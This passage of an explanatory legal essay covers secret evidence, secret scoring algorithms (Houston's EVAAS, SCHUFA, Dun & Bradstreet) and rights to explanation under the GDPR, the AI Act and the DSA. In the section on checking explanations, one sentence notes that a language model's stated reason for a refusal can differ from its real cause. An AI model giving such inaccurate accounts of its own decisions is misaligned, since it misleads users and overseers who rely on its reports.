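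### Can someone else answer for him?

The British system tries to compensate for secrecy with *special advocates*, the security-cleared lawyers who received ZZ's closed judgment. They represent the person at hearings that he and his own lawyers cannot attend. They see the secret material, argue that the government should disclose more of it, and cross-examine witnesses. The government must also give the court any material it knows of that helps the person.

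But a special advocate who has seen the secret material may not discuss the case with the person concerned unless the court permits it. The advocate has to request permission, and the Home Secretary can object. ZZ could still write to his special advocates through his own lawyer, but without permission they could only acknowledge receiving the letter.

A special advocate can notice that two reports contradict each other or that an informant had a motive to lie, but she has no way of knowing that the person was in hospital on the day of an alleged meeting. She would have to ask him where he was, and the question might reveal the secret. Judges face the same difficulty. An intelligent judge reading the UN's file on Kadi would have had little reason to suspect that the foundation had closed years before it supposedly joined Al-Qaeda.

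Judges can still recognize some weak cases. In *ZZ*, the Court of Appeal read both judgments and found the reasoning easily sufficient, which is some evidence that the secret case was strong. But a false allegation might also have looked strong if only ZZ could supply the innocent explanation, so the two courts' confidence is little evidence of what he would have said.

The discount the Court required for undisclosed evidence is a better answer. Suppose that 100 allegations look convincing on paper, and 30 of them are false. If the people concerned can respond, they refute 24 of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 76 that remain, 70 (92 percent) are true. If nobody can respond, all 100 remain, and only 70 percent are true. A judge who gives an undisclosed allegation the same weight as one that the person could answer but did not refute will therefore overestimate how likely it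 is to be true.

The discount is hard to apply. The judge would need to know how often convincing allegations fail once somebody answers them, and secret cases do not provide that information. The Court suggested no method for estimating the discount. Judges may also reasonably think that evidence such as an intercepted phone call needs a smaller discount than an informant's word, although an intercepted call can have an innocent explanation.

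Judges can also leave the secret material unread. When the Chinese drone maker DJI challenged its inclusion on an American list of companies linked to China's military, the government put a redacted report in the record and gave the full version only to the judge. According to the D.C. Circuit, the district court ruled against DJI on the unclassified record alone and saw no need to read the rest. DJI could therefore respond to everything the court relied on. But the hidden passages may help the challenger, and a judge can rule that out only by reading them. The amateur radio operators suspected that the studies the FCC had blacked out might help their case.

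### The case for secrecy

The governments in *Kadi* argued that evidence disclosed to a suspect could reach other people, who might use it to evade measures against terrorism. They added that evidence usually comes to the UN from a member state on condition that it stay confidential. If an EU court released it, that state might share less next time, and the EU could lose information about much more dangerous people.

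These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but usually weaker reasons to withhold the grounds. Kadi knew that he had helped to run the foundation and owned shares in the bank, and the UN had published the allegations online. Naming the Albanian companies would probably have been no more dangerous than naming the bank, unless the names could have exposed a source inside them.

Sometimes a gist identifies the source. If a suspect met with two people and one was an informant, telling him that the government knows about the meeting leaves him only two people to suspect. Under *ZZ*, the government must apparently tell him the substance anyway or stop relying on that ground. It could describe the allegation more generally, but a description vague enough to protect the informant may be too vague for the suspect to answer. The government may then have to admit to the country someone it has good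 reason to fear. The Court's rule would be easier to accept if the Court had discussed such a case.

The governments also objected that the Court had put EU states in an impossible position, because they must carry out UN listings but cannot force the United States or any other country to hand over its evidence. A real financier of terrorism could escape an EU freeze because a foreign intelligence service chose to protect its files. Kadi answered that the Commission had never asked the UN committee for a detailed account of the evidence. Even if it had asked and been refused, upholding the listing without that evidence would have let one government freeze a person's money across Europe indefinitely on its word alone.

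The UN had improved its procedure by then. From 2009 an independent ombudsperson helped the committee consider requests for removal from the list, and from 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejected it or a member referred it to the Security Council. The Court did not think this was an adequate substitute for review by a court. As Kadi's lawyers pointed out, the ombudsperson depended on countries' willingness to provide information, and someone seeking removal still could not see the evidence.

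The length of a freeze also matters. Officials can reasonably act on incomplete information when money may disappear within hours, and the Court allowed them to give their reasons afterwards. That urgency had long passed when the Commission listed Kadi again in 2008. The freeze had by then lasted seven years, which gave the EU time to look for evidence for the allegations. It had also disrupted his work and family life and marked him publicly as a suspected terrorist.

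## Scores from secret software: Houston teachers and an Austrian credit check

In *Kadi*, governments withheld evidence to protect intelligence sources. Companies that sell scoring software keep their methods secret to stop competitors from copying them. An organization that buys the scores may know as little about how they are calculated as the people it rates. A federal court in Texas and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) each had to decide what a person must be told in order to challenge a decision based on such a score.

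### How Houston rated its teachers

The Houston Independent School District began appraising teachers partly on their students' test results in 2011, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Test results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and for 30 percent in the 2014–15 school year. The rest depended on classroom practice and professional expectations.

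To measure the results, the school district licensed a statistical model called EVAAS from the software company SAS. It is a *value-added* model, which means that it tries to estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress. It compares the average growth in her students' test scores with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The difference is then divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The school district sorted the resulting number, the Teacher Gain Index, into five ratings:

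| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's students fall 3 points short of the state average. If the standard error is 1.4, her index is −3 / 1.4, or about −2.1, and she is in the lowest band. If the standard error is 1.6, her index is about −1.9 and she is in the band above. To check her rating, she would need to know how the software estimated the standard error as well as how it measured her students' growth.

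In 2012 the school district added low value-added growth to its list of reasons for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals on whether the district met it. The district fell far short of the goal, but 20 to 25 percent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The teachers' union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or changed posts without going through termination proceedings. The union sued in 2014, and nine teachers joined the case.

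### A score nobody could check

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them even to the school district. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to do so. It gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students who counted toward their scores. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the underlying code than any teacher could get.

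A data-entry mistake or a bug in the code could make a teacher's score wrong. The school district acknowledged that such mistakes happened but told teachers it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. Judge Stephen Smith was troubled by the cost argument, but more by its implication that the scores depended on one another. If one teacher's error could alter everyone's results, no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

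The legal test came from *Ferguson v. Thomas* (1970), in which a federal appeals court held that a school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her, with enough detail for her "to show any error that may exist". This is more demanding than the *Porter* standard for planning decisions, under which brief reasons on the main disputed points can be enough. A court applying *Ferguson* must ask what kinds of error are possible and whether the teacher knows enough to show each of them.

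Smith relied most on *Banks* (1982), a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director, but the samples no longer existed, so they could not be retested. The appeals court held that this was unfair, since the accuracy of the tests was likely to decide the case. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument in one respect, because nobody outside SAS could recalculate an EVAAS score, whereas a second laboratory can test the same urine.

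The school district replied that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to reproduce their scores "down to the last decimal point". But the district used two decimal places and rated a teacher at −2.01 worse than one at −1.99. The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith found it hard to believe that an officer would freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffective teachers.

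The school district's best argument was that the teachers could not use the Constitution to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but he wrote that those secrets did not entitle a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If the employer had a policy of dismissing people based on secret algorithms that denied them a fair hearing, the remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

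A principal who calls a lesson weak cannot write down the formula that led him to that judgment, but he can be questioned about it. Texas law gives a teacher facing termination the right to cross-examine every adverse witness, so she can ask the principal which lesson he saw and what was wrong with it. In Houston, nobody at the school district could have answered similar questions about a teacher's score. This difference partly answers the objection that nobody can reproduce human judgments either. The objection still has some force, because if courts demand reproducibility only from software, schools may return to impressions that are less accurate but easier to defend.

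### Correct calculation and good teaching

Smith distinguished two questions about the scores. One was whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, using the right data, working software and its own method. The other was whether a correctly calculated score measured good teaching. His ruling on the missing information concerned only the first question.

On the second point, the teachers argued that the scores were biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of classes, were volatile, and often disagreed with other measures of effectiveness. Smith held that the school district would win even if all this was true. The Constitution required only a rational connection between the policy and a legitimate goal, and governments may "use blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". One of the teachers' own experts had also agreed that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores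 correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

Smith also rejected the claim that the system was unconstitutionally vague, because teachers knew that low scores could cost them their jobs. He dismissed an equal-protection claim about an alleged policy of making supervisors match their classroom ratings to the scores. Only the procedural due process claim, about the missing information, survived. Smith ruled that it could go to trial, not that the teachers had won.

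The teachers lost on whether the scores measured good teaching mainly because the legal standard was so lenient. They knew enough about the method to list its weaknesses, but under that standard the weaknesses did not matter. More disclosure would probably not have helped them on this question, just as knowing the minister's reasons did not by itself shorten John Pierson's term. On whether the scores were correctly calculated, the law favored the teachers, but they lacked information.

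The parties settled in October 2017. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the school district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the national union's press release, *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT), the ban lasts as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores. Neither account mentions that the method was disclosed. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning sixth-grade teacher who had been rated ineffective. The settlement protected teachers like him from being dismissed over such scores in the future, but it apparently gave them no way to check whether their old scores were right.

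### Who has to explain a credit score

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A company may make such a decision if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents. She can then contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

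The German company SCHUFA rates consumers' creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

In its judgment on this dispute, the CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It had also pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

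Like the lender, Houston's school district made the formal decision without knowing the grounds that mattered. So did the European Commission when it froze Kadi's money based on a summary. The CJEU responded by imposing the duty on the company that knows those grounds. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the ruling rests on the factual finding about how banks behave. It may not cover a score that lenders treat as a minor consideration.

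### A ten-euro phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had because of a trade secret.

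The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the Austrian court held that she could not understand from this how it had reached her score. The agency provided nothing more, even after the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

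The Vienna court that heard her new case found that the information the agency had sent her, including a score, showed that she had very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The agency seemed to have explained a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal.

The court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know. The expert's minimum list was:

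- the personal data about her that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example if everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points.

To let her check whether this information was accurate, the expert added a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

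The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this was required by EU law. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let a person give her point of view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. She therefore has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The agency had to explain why its favorable result differed from the one that led to the refusal.

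The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that a company cannot meet this requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process. It also cannot refuse to explain because the process is complicated. The national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. This is called a *counterfactual explanation*.

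The two courts therefore applied different tests. Smith asked whether a teacher could verify her score, whereas the CJEU asked whether an ordinary person could understand how a company had used her data. An explanation short enough for an ordinary person to understand will usually leave out details needed to verify a score. The CJEU did not rule out that a company might have to provide its formula along with a readable explanation, but it quoted official guidelines under which companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm.

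### A score with three inputs

An invented example shows what people can do with different kinds of explanation. A phone company accepts customers who score at least 60. Everyone starts with 70 points, and the company adds or subtracts points for three inputs. One applicant's record looks like this:

| Input | Rule | Her record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at current address | +3 a year, for up to 10 years | 4 years | +12 |
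| Missed payments in the past three years | −15 each | 1 | −15 |
| Residents of her postcode area with unpaid debts | −2 per percentage point | 8 percent | −16 |

Her score is 70 + 12 − 15 − 16 = 51, so the company refuses her. But the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, she would have scored 66.

If the company sends her the formula and her score, she can put in her own details and look up the published figure for her area. She gets 66, which differs from the company's score by 15 points, exactly the penalty for one missed payment, so she can guess what went wrong. She can also see how much her neighbors' debts count against her. This works because the formula is simple. With 200 inputs that interact, she would need an expert and a copy of the data the company used.

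If the company names the three inputs but not their weights, she can still object to the use of her postcode and ask to see her payment record. But she can't tell which input made the difference. She may spend time proving that she has lived in her apartment for five years rather than four, which would raise her score only to 54.

**A counterfactual explanation.** If the company tells her that it would have accepted her without the missed payment, she spots the mistake at once. But it could just as truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her after seven years at the same address, which would give her 60 points. She might then wait three years and never learn about the false record. A company that gives only one counterfactual can steer people away from the fact they would have disputed. It should at least mention every input that alone could have changed the result.

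A counterfactual explanation may also hide an error in the software. Another applicant has lived at her address for nine years, really did miss one payment, and lives in the same area. She should score 70 + 27 − 15 − 16 = 66. Because of a bug, the software subtracts 25 points for the missed payment and gives her 56. The company truthfully tells her she would have passed if she had paid on time. She has no reason to doubt this, although under the company's own rules she should have passed even with the missed payment. She could find the bug by applying the formula to her own data, a kind of check the Houston teachers could not make.

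The main criticism of counterfactual explanations is that people learn from them how to meet a criterion but not whether it is justified. The first applicant would also have passed if she had lived in an area where no more than 3.5 percent of residents had unpaid debts. Knowing this, she could move, but she still wouldn't know why her neighbors' debts should count against her.

A provision of German law, quoted by the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, allows businesses to use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to predicting the behavior in question, according to a scientifically recognized statistical method. The score also may not rest exclusively on address data. The applicant could therefore dispute the relevance of her postcode, but she would need evidence on whether it helps to predict missed payments once the company already knows her own payment history. None of the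 three explanations, including the full formula, gives her that evidence. The penalty for her postcode is a general rule, so she would need the research behind it, as the fish smokers did in *Nova Scotia*.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, quotes legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on the right they want to use. Someone with a right to correct her data has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors affected the decision.

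Despite this criticism, counterfactual explanations are still useful for some purposes. Many people who are refused a phone contract only want to know what to change, like the disappointed developer in *Porter* who needs to judge whether a different scheme would succeed. Others suspect a mistake in their own record, and a well-chosen counterfactual may be the quickest way to find it. The CJEU said only that a national court could find such an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible, which seems to leave room for a court to require more when a person disputes the criterion itself.

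### Checking that an explanation is true

CK noticed a problem because the explanation she received contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that fitted the refusal would have been much harder to detect. Suppose the invented phone company wants to hide its use of postcodes. It tells the first applicant that everyone gets 31 points plus 5 for each year at the same address, up to ten years. That gives her 31 + 20 = 51, her actual score, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked the arithmetic.

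A second customer's score would expose the lie. Someone with ten years at the same address, no missed payments and an area rate of 2 percent scores 70 + 30 − 4 = 96 under the real formula but only 81 under the false one. Anyone can invent a formula that produces one score, so the Austrian expert's list of other scores would have been useful. It is hard to invent a formula that produces hundreds of actual scores unless it is close to the real one.

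But those scores, and the data needed to recalculate them, belong to other people, so CK's right to check her explanation conflicts with their privacy. The Houston teachers would have faced the same problem even if SAS had released its software, because they would have needed the test results of students across Texas to run it.

The CJEU ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Vienna court had suggested that an authority or court could also use the data to check the explanation independently. This could work well if the authority has the staff. CK would have to trust someone else's check, but that is still better than relying on the company's word.

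Reproducing a score does not show that the company relied on it. CK's file apparently contained a favorable result that had nothing to do with the refusal, so recalculating it perfectly would not have helped her. She needed the assessment that the phone operator had actually received, and the CJEU held that she could obtain it under her right of access to her own data. Similarly, the reason a language model gives for refusing a request can differ from what actually caused the refusal.

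### When the method is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their own data when this would reveal a company's business secrets. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because both sides' interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or the court, which may then order disclosure of all, some or, presumably, none of the protected details. Even then, secrecy cannot justify refusing the person all information.

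Under the Houston ruling, SAS could keep its secrets, but the school district could not dismiss teachers on the basis of its scores. Under the European ruling, a company may keep using a secret score as long as a judge or regulator can examine how it is calculated. The Houston approach is easier to apply because no judge has to understand the software. But it depends on a constitutional duty that binds only public bodies, so it would not have helped someone refused a phone contract by a private company.

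When only a judge can see the secret, the judge may not know the innocent explanation, as in terrorism cases. This problem is less serious in credit cases. CK is entitled to see the data about herself, so she can spot a payment that was never hers, while a court-appointed expert checks the formula. ZZ, the man excluded from Britain on secret evidence, could not check the facts about his own life because they were part of the secret.

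SCHUFA has since shown that a credit agency can disclose much more. It now offers a score of 100 to 999 points based on twelve criteria, and consumers see the same score that companies see. According to PwC Legal, consumers can see how strongly each criterion affects the result and recalculate their scores without statistical training. This weakens the claim that credit scoring depends on secrecy, although a simpler score may predict less well.

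SCHUFA reports in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25 percent of the businesses that used its older industry scores have begun using the new one, and that it expects about half of its customers to use it by the end of 2026. Someone refused by one of the other businesses still faces a problem close to CK's, because she can recalculate her new score perfectly and learn nothing about a refusal based on a different score.

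Some consumers also still think the calculation is unfair, even though they can see it. The federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv (2026), has collected their complaints. Consumers repeatedly reported that their ratings had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment behavior had changed. These consumers may see exactly how their points add up and still not know why each criterion is worth that many points.

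### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), a person can ask the *deployer*, the organization that uses an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for credit scoring, hiring and firing, school admissions and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

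Article 86 mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a human takes part. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a bank employee genuinely reviews each case. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) acknowledge that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. But they argue that Article 86 must still be somewhat wider, and that it covers in principle any use of an AI system's output that could substantially influence the result. An employer would then find it hard to avoid explaining a score by arguing, as Houston did, that it was only one factor.

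The right has limits. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR. It puts the duty on the deployer, but a bank that buys scores from an outside company may not know how that company calculates them. The bank could describe how it used the score but might be unable to say why the score was low. The text mentions the main elements of the decision but not the evidence for the criteria behind it.

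BEUC, a consumer group, wants official guidelines to interpret the right broadly. It argues that deployers should explain significant decisions without being asked, and give reasons if they refuse to explain one. It also wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognize breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to the authorities. The wording of Article 86 does not clearly require these measures.

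It is uncertain when the right takes practical effect. The AI Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the high-risk systems in the annex to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It kept the general starting date and did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. On its face, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

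A company could still argue that no system in the annex legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed rules include the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. The opposing argument is that lawmakers named the sections they wanted to postpone and could easily have added Article 86.

Operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin may be exempt for longer, because the Act applies to them only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that keeps its present scoring software unchanged might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Its customers would have to rely on the GDPR, which already gives them the right that CK used.

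## Content removal on large platforms: stated reasons, appeals and outside review

Credit agencies often keep their formulas secret, but social media companies publish most of their rules and apply them to enormous numbers of posts. European law requires these companies to explain each removal and lets users challenge it, first with the company and then with an outside body. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also created a board that can criticize the rules themselves.

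### What a platform must tell the user

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates online platforms in the EU. Under Article 17, a company owes the user a statement of reasons whenever it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records should preserve, lists what the statement must contain:

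- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances the company relied on;
- whether it used automated means;
- the law or the clause of its terms that it applied, and why the content falls under it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must also be specific enough, as far as reasonably possible, for the user to challenge the decision effectively in those ways. Lawmakers thus wrote the functional argument into a statute. But Article 17 only requires the company to explain why a post breaks a rule, not why it has the rule.

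### One photograph

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a photo. If Meta had said only that the photo broke its terms, the photographer could not have known whether Meta's software had missed the blurring over the model's nipples or a reviewer had objected to something else.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. The company must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong, give reasons for its answer, and not leave that answer entirely to software. Meta's complaint system apparently gave users little opportunity to argue their case. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced that the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding on November 30, 2026, and gave the company four months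 to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that Meta will add a field where users who challenge a removal can set out their arguments, and will accept up to three attached files. Reasons are less useful to people who cannot respond to them, and the prisoners in *Doody* needed reasons so that they could answer them in writing to the minister.

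Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. There are eleven such bodies. All of them are currently free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform has to engage with the process in good faith, but the body's rulings do not bind it, partly because critics feared that binding rulings would privatize the courts.

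The photographer took the case to one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), reviewers found that the blurring in the photo complied with Meta's rules and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

The photographer won because the photo complied with a published rule. An argument that Meta should allow unblurred nudity would probably have failed. Appeals Centre Europe checks decisions against the platform's own policies, which it reads with human rights in mind, and does not comment on policy in general.

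### How often users win

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the statements of reasons that platforms, including online shops, must file. It recorded about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. Software made 43 percent of the decisions without human involvement.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts the complaints that followed in the law's first two years, and Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures in the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025.

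| Type of challenge | Period | Number | Share decided against the platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the platform | First two years | 165 million | 30% | European Commission |
| Complaints to the platform | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% | Maynard |
| Outside disputes (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
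| Outside disputes (largest platforms) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% | Maynard |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all rulings | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% | Appeals Centre Europe |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% | Appeals Centre Europe |

The last two rows differ because platforms often fail to send the disputed content. If it has not arrived after 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default. Defaults made up 72 percent of its rulings, so its 88 percent mostly reflects how often platforms failed to cooperate. The 85.5 percent for all outside disputes probably includes many defaults too, since the platforms' reports do not separate them. The 59 percent excludes defaults but includes disputes over a platform's refusal to take down something a user reported. For removed posts alone, the figure was 52 percent.

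Very few users take disputes to an outside body. They filed 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The service is free, so cost is a poor explanation, unlike in the earlier example of the benefits office, where people who were given no reasons didn't appeal because an appeal cost more than they could expect to win. Many users may not know the service exists. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms do too little to tell them, and those who do know may doubt that a non-binding ruling is worth the trouble.

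### What a reversal rate can show

Users choose which decisions to contest, so a 39 percent reversal rate does not mean that 39 percent of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and always decides complaints correctly. If its notices are so vague that one user in ten complains regardless of the merits, it receives 100 complaints and reverses 10 percent of them. If its notices are clear, perhaps 60 of the 100 wronged users complain, along with 20 of the other 900, and the platform reverses 60 of 80 decisions, or 75 percent. The removals are equally accurate in both cases, but the reversal rate is higher in the second because clear notices help users tell which removals were wrong.

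A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, compared with 46.2 percent at TikTok. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, be less willing to admit them, or receive more complaints without merit. It reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, which fits the third explanation, although YouTube itself decides which complaints are unfounded.

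Platforms can also affect the figures by choosing which cases to send to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the user in 35 percent of the account suspensions it could examine, but it received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases. If platforms mainly sent the cases they expected to win, 35 percent is too low an estimate for the cases it could not examine.

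The number of reversals is more informative than the rate. Platforms reversed, at least in part, about 17.7 million of their own decisions in six months. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable at the time, for example if an online shop took down a product until the seller sent a missing certificate. Even so, the appeal system corrects millions of decisions. Estimating how many mistakes nobody contests would require reviewing a random sample of all removals.

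### How good the filed reasons are

In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions on their own terms, so the clause they applied is usually the most important part of the explanation. Yet the most common violation recorded in the Commission's database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research that found most filed statements mention only a breach of the terms. Such statements resemble the form letters that ended research grants in California.

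The notices that users receive may explain decisions better than the statements that platforms file, because platforms have to remove personal data before filing and a specific explanation often has to describe the user's post. But the German regulator received 2,033 complaints in 2025 about possible breaches of the Digital Services Act. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, people mainly criticized poor justifications for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals.

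Researchers have tried to fill the gap with language models that match a filed statement to the most relevant clause of the platform's policy. This could help someone study a platform's removal patterns. But it gives an individual user only a guess about which clause might justify the removal, and the platform may have acted on a different one.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million of the statements with the summary reports that eight social media platforms published for the second half of 2025, to check whether the statements are accurate. Both sources describe the same decisions, so their totals should roughly agree. Facebook's and Instagram's mostly did, but YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, and the database contained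 only 170,000 of them.

The platforms also reported automation inconsistently. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but filed no statement labeling a decision fully automated. A user who believes that a person reviewed her post may see no point in arguing that software failed to recognize a joke.

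A mismatch shows that at least one of the two sources is wrong or counts differently, but it doesn't show which. Both come from the platform, so the same mistake could appear in both. Comparing them would miss it, just as checking only the credit score would miss the false formula that happened to produce the right one.

### When the platform sends nothing

Account suspensions have become the most common type of dispute at Appeals Centre Europe. To review a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta supplied this content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile.

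A platform that cannot find the post may also have lost its record of why it acted, as Florida did when its computer system deleted the income calculation. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) say in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision from beginning to end. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in closer cooperation. But User Rights had the same experience as Appeals Centre Europe. Of the cases where it needed the platform to supply the restricted content, it decided 66 percent on the ground that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor.

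As in *Cunningham*, failing to explain a decision counts against the decision-maker. But unlike a court, which can quash the decision, a dispute body can only send its ruling to the platform, and the user may remain suspended without learning why.

The outcome after an outside body rules depends heavily on the platform. At TikTok, almost 90 percent of the disputes that User Rights handled ended as it had recommended, including those in which it agreed with the platform. At Meta the figure was about 13 percent. Users got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok and less than 7 percent of the time at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 1,000 rulings on hate speech reported by three civil society groups, and it knew of only a handful that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube had carried out.

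Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of platforms on these disputes, put more of the blame on the fees, arguing that a free service encourages more disputes of lower quality. Nearly half of the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe were outside its scope or lacked necessary information, which gives the argument some support. But the argument doesn't explain why platforms send so little content in the eligible cases.

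Meta's November 2026 commitments may not change this much. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and lists unjustified account suspensions among the problems they leave unsolved. An outside study for the European Commission, summarized in the Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, also lists exchanging case information and implementing rulings among the system's main difficulties.

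### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created and funded the Oversight Board, which started hearing cases in 2020. The Board chooses a small number of disputes about posts on Meta's platforms to review, and Meta has promised to carry out its ruling on each post unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may reject them, but it has to respond publicly, normally within 60 days. The trust that administers the Board also gave Appeals Centre Europe its founding grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*.

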